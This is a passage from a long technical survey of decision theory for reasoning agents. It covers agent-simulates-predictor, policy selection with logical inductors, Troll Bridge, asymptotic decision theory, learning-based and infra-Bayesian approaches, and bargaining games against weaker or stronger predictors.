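Exploration also keeps the conditional estimates usable. *Musings on Exploration* explains that conditioning on a rare event means dividing by a very small probability, which magnifies any error. Suppose the price of "the agent one-boxes and the box is full" is off by a tenth of a cent. This changes the conditional probability by 0.2 percentage points if "the agent one-boxes" costs 50 cents, but by 10 points if it costs 1 cent.

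But the usual kind of exploration misleads the agent in ASP. If the agent one-boxes at random on day *n*, the predictor fails to predict this and leaves the box empty, so the agent learns that one-boxing pays nothing. It needs to learn what happens when it one-boxes predictably. Yet if the inductor itself can predict the exploration, it may have no reliable estimates for the actions the agent won't take.

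Demski's solution is to make the exploration unpredictable on day *f*(*n*) but predictable afterwards. He does this with a statement about its own price. Suppose the statement is true exactly when its price on day *m* is below 1 cent, and the agent explores whenever it is true. If the price were reliably below 1 cent, the statement would be reliably true, and traders would make money by buying it. So the price stays close to 1 cent, and the agent explores about 1% of the time in a pattern that the early inductor can't predict. Anyone who runs the inductor past day *m* can tell from the price whether the agent is exploring.

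The list of policies must grow with *n*, so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, the inductor's estimates for most of the policies will be unreliable, and the agent will tend to choose a policy whose estimate is too high. Suppose a thousand policies are each worth $1,000 and the estimates are wrong by random amounts of up to $500. The highest estimate will then probably be nearly $1,500.

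The market can correct this if the list grows slowly. Suppose the chosen policies are worth δ less than their estimates on average. A trader can bet that every policy whose estimate is within some amount smaller than δ of the highest is overrated. If the overrating persisted, this trader would make unlimited profits, which a logical inductor doesn't allow. The list has to be short enough for the trader to do this in the time it has. Demski thought it very likely that some rate of growth would work, but he did not calculate one.

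### ASP with three stages of reasoning

In LaVictoire's models of ASP, the predictor has stronger axioms and the agent has more computing power. With logical inductors, only the computing power matters, because an inductor that runs long enough learns to trust the results of stronger systems. Demski's predictor therefore runs the same inductor as the agent, but only up to day *g*(*n*). Policy selection works when *f*(*n*) is well below *g*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) is low enough for the agent to know the forecast by day *n*.

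Demski considers a series of such problems, one for each *n*. On day *f*(*n*), the agent compares two policies, always one-boxing and doing whatever looks best on day *n*. It has tried both while exploring. The predictor runs until day *g*(*n*), which is after day *f*(*n*), so it has the prices the agent used and can learn to predict the agent's choice. It fills the box if the agent chose to always one-box, and leaves it empty if the agent chose to do whatever looks best on day *n*, since that means two-boxing. The prices on day *f*(*n*) come to reflect these results, so the agent chooses to always one-box.

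By day *n* the agent knows that the box is full. It still leaves the $1,000 behind, because its policy doesn't use this knowledge.

| How far the predictor runs the inductor | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not as far as day *f*(*n*) | The agent can know the forecast before it chooses a policy, so it two-boxes | $1,000 |
| Well past day *f*(*n*), but not to day *n* | The agent chooses a policy first, and the predictor responds to it | $1,000,000 |
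| Past day *n* | The predictor has more computing power than the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, and responds to the policy | $1,000,000 |

The predictor is not always right. If the agent settles on one-boxing or two-boxing, the inductor's forecasts become accurate in the long run, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate on any particular day.

Since the predictor works with probabilities, it needs a rule for how much money to put in the box. It might put in the full $1,000,000 whenever it considers one-boxing at least 95% likely. An agent that one-boxes with probability *r*, where *r* is at least 95%, then expects $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − *r*). With *r* at 95.1%, this is $1,000,049, or $49 more than it would get by always one-boxing. Demski points out that the best policy is to one-box only slightly more often than the cutoff requires.

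This policy has to draw its randomness from the prices after day *g*(*n*). Otherwise the predictor could tell when the agent was going to two-box, and it would leave the box empty on those occasions. The agent also needs a safety margin, because it loses the million if the predictor's estimate falls even slightly below 95%. A gain of $49 is worth pursuing only if the chance of that loss is less than about 1 in 20,000.

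Another predictor might put in an amount proportional to its confidence. If it considers one-boxing likely with probability *q*, it puts in $1,000,000 × *q*. The agent receives this sum whichever action it takes, plus $1,000 when it two-boxes. If the predictor's confidence matches the agent's real frequency of one-boxing, the expected payoff is

1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000 + 999,000*q*.

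This expected payoff rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of $1,000,000 at *q* = 1. An agent that one-boxes 95% of the time expects $950,050, and each further percentage point of two-boxing costs it $9,990. The agent therefore chooses to always one-box.

Choosing a program also helps with the harder variants that Mennen faced. If the agent has to hand in a simulation of the predictor, its policy can run the simulation, hand it in and still one-box. If the agent needs the simulation to learn the rules, its policy can be to one-box if they turn out to be those of ASP, but the early inductor must then have some idea in advance of what the rules might be.

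### Why short proofs don't do the same job

A proof-based agent can also win ASP by stopping its proof search early. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes a hypothetical agent that reasons in PA and has far more time than the predictor. The predictor uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent to look for a proof that the agent one-boxes. If the agent searches only briefly, it can see that one-boxing now would leave a short proof for the predictor to find. It has no proof of a higher payoff, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

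The participant saw no way for this agent to stop early in ASP but think longer when that would help. To make that choice, the agent would have to prove, within a single limit on proof length, that it is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent does. Within the same limit, it would also have to prove that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in the time it has, so that waiting can't get the agent the contents of both boxes. The limit would have to be low for the first proof and high for the second. The participant thought it very unlikely that any limit would allow both, because of the restrictions Löb's theorem places on short proofs.

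A logical inductor can learn from the predictor's record that the predictor is reliable, without having to prove it. It therefore probably passes through a period in which it expects the forecasts to be accurate in general but hasn't yet computed the one that matters.

### The choice of *f*

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only if *f* is chosen well, and he has no principle for choosing it. On day *f*(*n*), the agent's beliefs must be good enough to compare policies, but the agent must not yet know the forecast. For any *f* that keeps growing, there is a predictor whose finishing time grows more slowly, so it finishes before the agent chooses a policy. A designer who knows the predictor in advance can choose a slower-growing *f*, but the agent then learns more slowly.

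The delay can be enormous when *f* grows slowly. Suppose the inductor's prices become sensible on day 100. If *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, the agent makes sensible choices from *n* = 10,000. If *f*(*n*) is the logarithm to base 10, it does so only from *n* = 10^100, and if *f*(*n*) is the logarithm of that logarithm, only from *n* = 10^(10^100). A designer cannot, in general, calculate the day on which an inductor's prices become reliable.

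The same trade-off appears in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin. The agent agrees to pay as long as the coin is too hard to compute by day *f*(*n*). With a slower *f*, the agent also pays when the coin is easier to compute, but it takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take more far-fetched possibilities seriously.

In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary goal. The builder examines the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. This is ASP with the agent's existence in place of the million, and policy selection succeeds if the agent doesn't yet know on day *f*(*n*) that it exists. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor sense data or axioms about the agent from the start. The agent could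 then infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and no choice of *f* would be early enough.

Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the discussion, asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very start and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognize the problems. Armstrong also suggested committing in advance to ignore the result of the coin. Demski accepted this as reasoning about one special case but doubted that all information divides neatly into what the agent should use and what it should ignore. A policy can instead specify a response to each thing the agent might learn.

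Richard Ngo, a researcher who also writes on LessWrong, proposed adding another level. The agent would first run the inductor to day *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those prices to choose a rule. It would then apply that rule to the day-*f*(*n*) prices to choose a policy, which would turn the day-*n* prices into an action. Ngo suggested this for large enough *n*, and *n* would have to be very large. If *f* is the base-10 logarithm and *n* is 10^100, then *f*(*n*) is 100 and *f*(*f*(*n*)) is 2, so the agent would make the most important decision using prices from the inductor's second day.

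Martín Soto replied that further levels can help in particular cases, and that he had tried some himself. More levels protect better against learning something too soon, but they also give more power to a very early and possibly foolish reasoner. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent that has learned too little has chaotic beliefs. To know exactly which facts to learn first, the agent must either have already thought at length, and so learned the facts it wanted to avoid, or have started with the right beliefs by luck.

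Soto's argument rules out a method that works for every problem, but it allows an *f* that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski also thought it better in principle to follow human intuitions about what to set aside. An AI that sets aside too much might give control to beings we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too little might miss chances to cooperate with others that reason as it does.

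### A policy the agent can't revise

Once the agent has chosen a policy on day *f*(*n*), it keeps that policy even if it later thinks of a better one. In ASP this is an advantage, because an agent that could choose again on day *n* would predictably switch to two-boxing. But in other problems the early inductor may have made a mistake, and the agent has no general way to tell those cases from ones like ASP.

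If the agent has to make several decisions, it can choose a single policy for the whole sequence and apply it to each new observation. Demski expected that such a policy would usually gain nothing by replacing itself with another of similar speed, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do the same. But the early inductor may have chosen a policy that never does this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices, but he doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

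### Troll Bridge

A better choice of *f* can't help with Troll Bridge, a problem that Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses only because it is exploring. In Demski's version, staying put is worth 5, crossing safely is worth 10 and being blown up is worth 0. The agent should cross when it isn't exploring, but it eventually stops.

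The argument uses Löb's theorem, under which a system that proves "if X is provable, then X is true" also proves X. Here X is the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that by day *f*(*n*) there is a proof of X.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway. It must be either exploring or following the policy that it considers best.
3. If *n* is large enough, the day-*f*(*n*) prices respect the proof. The agent expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the policy it considers best is to stay.
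4. The agent must therefore be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, which means that X is true.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent's system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it then proves X.

Once the agent finds this proof, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Finding the proof makes its conclusion true, as with the spurious proofs that mislead simpler agents. A slower *f* only delays this, because the early inductor will eventually find the proof as long as *f* keeps growing. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's longer account of the problem, applies the argument to a logical-inductor agent that explores but has no early stage. That agent may cross safely for a long time before it finds the proof and stops.

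In a related version for an agent that assigns probabilities, Demski sets the gain from a safe crossing at 10 and the loss from an explosion at only a millionth. The agent still refuses to cross because it is certain that the bridge would blow up, so it isn't weighing a risk. By contrast, an agent that learns by trial and error, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it initially expects success, since only its exploratory crossings fail.

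Some readers thought the refusal sensible, because an agent that knows it would cross only by making an error, and that errors blow up the bridge, has good reason not to cross. Demski replied that this reasoning is circular. He compared the agent to a chess player who sees a winning queen sacrifice but rejects it, thinking that only a bad player would make such a move and would then spoil the attack. After some debate he conceded that a player may reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign of more mistakes to come. He still objected when the expected mistakes are the only reason the move looks foolish.

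Removing exploration would eliminate the condition that triggers the troll, but the agent needs exploration, or a similar rule, to avoid spurious beliefs about actions it never takes.

Christiano doubted the argument itself. He thought it required great care with Löb's theorem and with the phrase "large enough", and he asked what would happen if one trader started with 90% of the market's wealth and was determined to make the agent cross. Demski, who had not checked his proof sketch in detail, replied that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a proof appears, the trader is ruined at once. He agreed that the proof might fail if prices only move quickly towards 100%.

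Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* follows this up, using payoffs of 0.5 for staying, 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for an explosion. If prices jump as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably stops crossing. The standard logical inductor seems to fail too, for a reason Diffractor had not expected. When a proof appears, traders can buy unlimited amounts of the proved statement, because they cannot lose money in any remaining possibility. They can easily outbid the determined trader, so a proof that crossing is bad would still stop the agent from crossing, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

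Diffractor then limited how many shares a trader may buy or sell at once. In this market, the determined trader buys shares in a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and commits its whole budget if the price falls to 50.5 cents. As long as its budget lasts, crossing looks better than staying, which is worth 0.5. The traders who sell to it get at most 51 cents for shares that usually turn out to be worth $1, so they lose money on average. If the determined trader starts with enough money, it should almost certainly outlast them, and the agent keeps crossing. This agent might cross even if there were a proof that crossing is bad, so the step from "X is provable" to "X is true" fails, and the argument no longer produces a proof of X.

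The result assumes that proofs of explosions do not appear sooner than proofs of safe crossings. It also depends on a conjecture about gambling that Diffractor was confident of but had not proved. The new market keeps all the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors, but it is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by placing ever larger bets on statements that are already settled. Diffractor called the design "horribly hacky" and expected that a real solution would not use exploration at all.

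In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objected to any solution that has the agent take proofs less seriously. Traders can make free money from the gap between a price and a proved result, so every ordinary standard for good beliefs favors closing it. The only reason to leave it open is the bad outcome at the bridge. He preferred to let the agent judge its actions by separate counterfactual estimates, which would agree with its conditional probabilities in situations that arise but not necessarily in situations it merely supposes. An agent that supposed there was a proof against crossing could then still expect crossing to go well, and would cross. The supposed proof would no longer make its own conclusion true, so the argument would fail at its third step. Demski had not yet worked out a theory for producing these estimates.

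## Learning from many similar problems

An agent that judges its actions by counterfactual estimates, as Demski proposed for Troll Bridge, needs a way to form those estimates. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), an earlier proposal, forms them by testing models of the world over a long series of similar problems. Diffractor revised the theory in 2018 in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*.

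### Asymptotic decision theory

An embedder is a function that models a whole decision problem. It takes an agent as input and returns a payoff, possibly with some randomness. One embedder for ASP gives the agent's program to the predictor to examine, then runs the same program to choose the boxes. It returns $1,000,000 for the program "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box".

The ADT agent has a logical inductor, a finite list of embedders and a finite list of simple agents that it can imitate. After each round, the inductor learns what payoff the agent really received. The agent chooses as follows:

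1. For each embedder, estimate the payoff it returns when the input is the ADT agent itself, and compare this with the estimated real payoff. Discard the embedder if the difference is above a tolerance that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. Diffractor calls this step the "reality filter".
2. For each remaining embedder, estimate what an agent would earn in it by imitating whichever simple agent does best there.
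3. Pick the embedder with the highest estimate, and imitate the simple agent that does best in it.

Step 3 is optimistic, but if the agent earns less than it expected, the embedder it relied on is less likely to pass the filter next time. Diffractor also proves that if some embedder generates the payoffs, the two estimates in step 1 converge for that embedder, so the agent doesn't discard it in the long run.

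ADT gets ASP right because it can evaluate its options without random exploration, which misleads an agent when the predictor can't foresee it. The ADT agent puts the programs "always one-box" and "always two-box" into the embedder. Even a weak predictor can foresee what these programs do, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing. If the agent comes to rely on this embedder, it always one-boxes, and the predictor fills the box.

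The agent's optimism is safe only because its list of embedders is finite. Suppose the list is infinite and the embedders differ in how many electric shocks a button gives before it starts giving rewards. After ten shocks, the agent has evidence against every embedder with fewer than ten, but under the embedder with exactly ten, the next press gives a reward. However many shocks the agent has had, the list contains an embedder under which the next press gives a reward. The agent therefore keeps pressing, even if the real button only ever gives shocks. With a finite list, the agent would eventually have evidence against every embedder under which the button gives rewards.

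ADT also treats each round as a separate choice, so it can't plan a sequence of actions. And it does not pay in counterfactual mugging.

### Why ADT goes wrong in games

Researchers set ADT aside for a while because they thought two ADT agents would crash into each other in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Diffractor found that they had confused an agent that uses a single embedder with one that chooses among three. If an agent with three embedders kept going straight, it would keep crashing, and the embedder in which its opponent swerves would fail the reality filter, leaving the other two, which both favor swerving.

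Diffractor then described a different failure in the same game. Suppose that swerving is worth $50, going straight while the other driver swerves is worth $100, and a crash is worth nothing. An ADT agent plays against a copy of itself. It can swerve, go straight or use a random device that swerves 75% of the time. Its list holds two embedders:

- In embedder A, both drivers use whatever program fills the gap. The random device does best, earning 0.75 × $50 + 0.25 × 0.75 × $100 = $56.25.
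- In embedder B, the program replaces only the first driver, and the second is still an ADT agent.

Both embedders pass the reality filter because they return the same payoff when the program is the ADT agent itself. They differ only in the payoffs they return when the agent is replaced by another program, and the filter doesn't test those.

If the agent always relied on A, its copy would swerve 75% of the time. Going straight would then earn $75 in B, so the agent would switch to B. If it always relied on B, it and its copy would each swerve half the time, and it could expect only $50, so it would switch back to A. Diffractor thinks the agent's choice of embedder becomes unpredictable, though there is no proof that this is the only stable outcome. With these payoffs, the agent uses A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. Each embedder then seems to offer $56.25, but the agent averages about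 $52.73.

The same conflict can arise in ASP. Suppose the list also has an embedder in which the predictor always examines the ADT agent, whatever program chooses the boxes. Once the agent reliably one-boxes, two-boxing earns $1,001,000 in this embedder, so the agent prefers this embedder. But if it then reliably two-boxes, the embedder in which one-boxing earns $1,000,000 looks better again. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to how often the agent one-boxes, the two embedders look equally good when the agent one-boxes 99.9% of the time. The agent then averages $999,001, a loss of only about 0.1%, compared with 6% in chicken. But it no longer settles on one-boxing, so its behavior depends on which embedders its designer lists.

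The original paper on ADT included a theorem that an agent optimizing for an embedder does at least as well on that embedder as any simple agent on its list. Diffractor showed that the theorem is false, even for a game in which two players with the same strategy only have to make the same move. "Always left" and "always right" both succeed every time, so the original method treats them as equally good and mixes them half and half. The players then match only half the time.

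### Learning by trial and error

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, took a different approach in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She argued that a decision theory can't assume the agent already has a model of the problem, because a realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, including how the predictor behaves. She therefore considers a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. In her view, any reinforcement-learning algorithm, one that learns from rewards, will learn to one-box because one-boxing earns it more money.

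This holds if the predictor foresees every choice, including random experiments, but it can fail if the predictor knows only how likely the agent is to make each choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this case in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In one of their examples, other drivers know that a self-driving car is generally timid, so they may cut in front of it without knowing what it will do that day.

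Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. If the agent one-boxes with probability *r*, the box is full with probability *r*. The average payoffs are then:

- One-boxing: 10*r*
- Two-boxing: 10*r* + 5
- The policy as a whole: *r* × 10*r* + (1 − *r*) × (10*r* + 5) = 5 + 5*r*

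The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But the learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and increasingly takes the action with the higher estimate. If it starts by choosing at random, one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10, so it two-boxes more often. As it does, both averages fall, but two-boxing always earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner ends up earning 5.

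Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it prescribes is the best action for an agent that has that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box. A learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, because its estimate for two-boxing may stay inaccurate. In some other problems, a learner never settles on any policy.

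The paper doesn't limit the predictor's computing power or let the agent calculate the forecast. But its predictor, like the one in ASP, can't foresee individual random choices. A trial-and-error learner that keeps exploring would therefore learn to two-box in ASP as well, if the predictor can otherwise tell how often the learner one-boxes.

### Is one-boxing worth it in the first round?

Demski asked Kosoy what her kind of learner would do in repeated ASP. He worried that it might switch back and forth, as ADT does, between a model in which it controls the forecast and one in which it doesn't. Kosoy answered that the agent one-boxes if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, because the agent can then model the predictor and discover that a run of one-boxing fills the box. She said the agent eventually two-boxes if the predictor only analyzes its source code, but she doubted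 that this version was a fair problem.

Demski then imagined an agent that cares so little about the future that $1,000 now outweighs the later gains from one-boxing. Kosoy replied that this agent should two-box, because it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain".

An example with two rounds shows what they disagree about. Let γ be the discount factor, so that $1 in round 2 is worth γ dollars in round 1. The predictor knows nothing at first and leaves the box empty in round 1. It fills the box in round 2 only if the agent one-boxed in round 1. There is no third round, so the agent two-boxes in round 2. Its choice in round 1 is then worth:

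- One-boxing: γ × $1,001,000
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + γ × $1,000

One-boxing is better if γ is above 0.001. When γ is 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,900 and two-boxing is worth $1,900. When γ is 0.0005, one-boxing is worth $500.50 and two-boxing is worth $1,000.50, so Kosoy's advice to two-box is correct.

Kosoy added that such an agent would still commit to one-boxing in the next round if the predictor could see the commitment. It would then get $1,000 in round 1 and $1,000,000 in round 2, worth $1,500 in total when γ is 0.0005.

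Demski accepted the advice for a predictor that begins by guessing. But suppose that both sides can think before round 1. The predictor is much slower than the agent, but it has the agent's source code and has learned from similar cases, so its first forecast is probably right. If its forecasts are right in both rounds, the totals are:

- Foreseeably one-boxing twice: $1,000,000 + γ × $1,000,000
- Foreseeably two-boxing twice: $1,000 + γ × $1,000

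The one-boxer gets a thousand times as much as the two-boxer, whatever γ is. Even an agent that cares only about round 1 would get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 by one-boxing. Demski concluded that steep discounting doesn't justify two-boxing in this case.

Patience doesn't solve the problem either if later rounds are the agent's only reason to one-box. In a two-round game, the agent has no such reason in round 2, and a predictor that understands this leaves the box empty. One-boxing in round 1 therefore can't fill the box in round 2, so the agent has no reason to one-box in round 1 either. With γ at 0.9, it gets $1,900, while an agent that predictably one-boxes in both rounds gets $1,900,000. Demski pointed out that the same reasoning can undo many rounds of cooperation if the agent knows which round is last.

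Kosoy objected that an agent with much more computing power could make the first forecast wrong by doing the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the predictor's first forecast would be right. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and it would then also learn that one-boxing earns more.

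### Repeated play in logical time

Demski answers that the agent can get its experience by thinking. He uses the informal idea of "logical time", in which one calculation comes after another if it depends on the other's result. He says all games are repeated games in logical time, because an agent can work out what happens in smaller versions of a game before playing it, and learn from these as it would from earlier rounds. One smaller version is the same game with less thinking time for both sides.

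In a post, Finnveden sketched how this could work in ASP. The agent spends the first part of its thinking time practicing on small, randomly chosen problems, trying only to maximize its score in each one. In some of them, it does better if it decides early, while a slower predictor can still follow its reasoning. It can learn to recognize such problems and then decide early in the real one.

The agent has to learn this while the predictor can still follow it. Suppose the agent can take a trillion steps before it must choose, and the predictor can follow only the first billion. If each practice problem takes a million steps, the agent can finish at most 1,000 of them in that first billion. An agent that needs 2,000 will learn too late, and Demski accepts that its best option is then probably to two-box.

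In real repeated play, one-boxing can bring money in later rounds, so even a CDT agent has a reason to do it, and this doesn't show what to do when there is only one round. Demski's practice problems avoid this objection because the agent scores each one separately and doesn't one-box in one to earn more in the next. But the agent still needs problems to practice on, and its designer has to decide which ones count as similar. An agent that practices mostly on problems where longer thought helps may learn to wait.

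Demski also sees a difficulty in applying results about real repeated games, which often concern strategies that respond to the previous round. An agent that learns from every similar case it can think of has no definite previous round.

Kosoy preferred to give the agents real experience. She suggested studying a population of learners that meet in pairs for single games, with each able to read the other's source code. They could then learn to reason about source code without having to prove theorems about it. Each game stays separate, but this approach also requires a history of similar games.

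Demski and Kosoy also discussed giving the agent a way to bind itself. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it had learned much, and Kosoy proposed that every commitment expire after a finite time. Demski thought that choosing this time would raise the same problem as choosing *f* in policy selection.

### Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Kosoy and Alex Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their world completely. Kosoy explained it on the podcast AXRP. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over everything that might happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. For example, it can specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff in the worst case that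 its hypotheses allow.

For Newcomb's problem, the agent uses a hypothesis that lets the predictor make any forecast. It adds a peculiar rule, that if a forecast turns out to be wrong, the agent receives an infinite payoff. The agent never sees this happen, because the predictor is always right, so the rule fits everything it observes. The payoffs under this hypothesis are:

| | Forecast is "one-box" | Forecast is "two-box" | Worst case |
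|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong forecast can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the forecast will be right and one-boxes. A later version of the theory replaces the infinite payoff with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

Kosoy claims that this works for a large class of problems with predictors, including counterfactual mugging. If an agent meets the same finite problem repeatedly, its prior includes the relevant hypothesis, and the predictor is right, the agent comes to earn as much as the best policy that UDT could have chosen in advance. The guarantee is for patient agents, whose discount factor approaches 1, so it doesn't settle the dispute about agents that care mainly about the first round.

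The problem must also satisfy a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has zero probability. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes breaks this condition if the predictor fills the box only for agents that would one-box on seeing the million. A predictor that wrongly expects two-boxing leaves the box empty, so the agent never faces a full box and cannot show that the prediction was wrong. The theory succeeds if the box is sometimes full regardless of the prediction, because a full box then has a nonzero probability and the agent's response to it matters. Kosoy considered it "a little hacky" to add randomness on purpose.

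None of this deals directly with a predictor weaker than the agent. The guarantee requires correct forecasts but sets no condition on how much computing the predictor or the agent does. In ASP, the agent can predict the predictor, but in the AXRP interview Kosoy reasoned that an agent can't predict something in the world that can predict it, which is why the agent needs incomplete hypotheses.

In her exchange with Demski, Kosoy had already sketched an extension that does cover this case, which she calls Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has access to a computer, and one of its possible actions is to run a program. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that requires too much computation for the predictor to follow. In that case, the predictor might assume that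 the agent will two-box.

The agent can then learn the hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and I one-box, the box will be full", which guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent may also learn exactly how the forecast depends on its own state, but that hypothesis guarantees only $1,000 because it doesn't determine what the agent's state will be. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the higher guarantee, so it one-boxes without running any expensive programs.

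This resembles the remedy Slepnev rejected, in which the agent decides not to predict Omega. He wanted a general theory that would yield the solution by itself, and here the agent finds it through a general rule for learning. But the agent needs many rounds to learn the hypothesis, and its prior has to allow that running a program might change what the predictor does. Kosoy also assumes that the agent can't exploit the predictor. She outlines the argument but doesn't prove it.

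### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to agents that reason about each other. Its agents form hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves. Each agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, as in EDT. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates because it expects its twin to make the same choice.

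Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a kind of equilibrium, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices relate to the other agents' choices. The proof requires each agent to give some probability to the true universe from the start, which is hard to arrange when that universe contains other agents that also make predictions. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let such agents reason consistently about one another.

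This result is about agents that can all predict each other, so it doesn't address the unequal computing power in ASP. There, an agent benefits from treating its own choice as evidence only until it has computed the predictor's forecast.

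## When the predictor is another player

The predictor in ASP follows a rule about when to fill the box and gains nothing from the agent's choice. But in bargaining or conflict, whoever tries to predict the agent usually wants something from it, and may benefit from knowing that the agent will first work out what the other player will do and then choose its best response.

### Slepnev's number game

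Slepnev's 2010 list of open problems, posted as cousin_it, includes a game he called "the stupid winner paradox" just after ASP. In Soares and Fallenstein's description, the players are a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

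If the agent has simulated the human and knows that the human will write *n*, its best answer is 10 − *n*, the largest number that keeps the total within the limit.

| Human writes | Agent's best answer | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or $0 | $0 |

A human who expects the agent to answer this way should write 9. Writing 10 is riskier, because the agent then gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

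A proof-based agent that starts its proof search with the highest payoff reaches the same result. The human's reasoning is a computation that outputs 9, so PA can prove that the human writes 9 and that writing 1 therefore yields $1. If PA is sound, it can't prove a higher payoff for any number, so the agent writes 1.

The human needs to know very little about the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the human only remembers hearing that UDT is a powerful predictor. Even an unreliable rumor could be enough. Suppose the agent writes 5 whenever it fails to foresee the human's number. Writing 5 then earns the human $5 for certain, while writing 9 earns $9 × *q* on average, where *q* is the probability that the agent foresees the 9. Writing 9 is better if *q* exceeds about 56%.

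Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage, and find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent. A reader had asked Slepnev whether he meant the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Slepnev's game is different because both players write a number, but the simulation makes the two games very similar. The agent treats the human's number as settled by the time it considers its own, so the human in effect proposes a split and the agent accepts it.

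The rules don't favor the human. Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own number. That includes 9 and 1 as well as 5 and 5, the split Slepnev expected between two superintelligences. The human gets the larger share because only the agent can work out the other player's number and adapt to it.

Nesov called the human "a $9 rock", the same objection he had made to ASP. Dai again replied that the weaker party is reasoning about its opponent, and that the human writes 9 because this agent will simulate any decision and then play the best response to it. Dai still considered the problem open.

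His reply suggests comparing whole policies for the agent, assuming that the human foresees which one it follows.

| Agent's policy | Human writes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer to the human's number | 9 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $9 |

The last policy requires the agent to write 9 even if its simulation shows that the human has also written 9. The agent would then get nothing, when it could have had $1. The policy helps the agent only if the human foresees it and gives way.

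### Chicken against a stronger reasoner

A crash in Chicken leaves both players much worse off than when they started, while a failed bargain in the number game leaves them where they were. The payoffs below are in dollars, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| First driver goes straight | 9, 1 | −35, −35 |

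In the comments on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), one participant argued that others can't exploit an agent for thinking more. The participant described a proof-based agent that finds the highest lower bound on each action's payoff that is provable in Peano arithmetic, then takes the action with the higher bound.

With these payoffs, swerving always guarantees at least $1. Going straight guarantees $9 if PA proves that the other driver will then swerve, and otherwise only −$35. The agent therefore swerves unless it can prove that the other driver will. This works well against several opponents:

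- Against a driver who swerves whenever the agent doesn't, it goes straight and gets $9.
- Against a copy of itself, it swerves, and both get $5.
- Against a madman who never swerves, it swerves and gets $1, which is the most it can get.

Another participant asked what a human should do against this agent if the agent had vastly more computing power. The human should go straight. The agent will simulate the human, prove that the human goes straight, and swerve. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, as in the number game.

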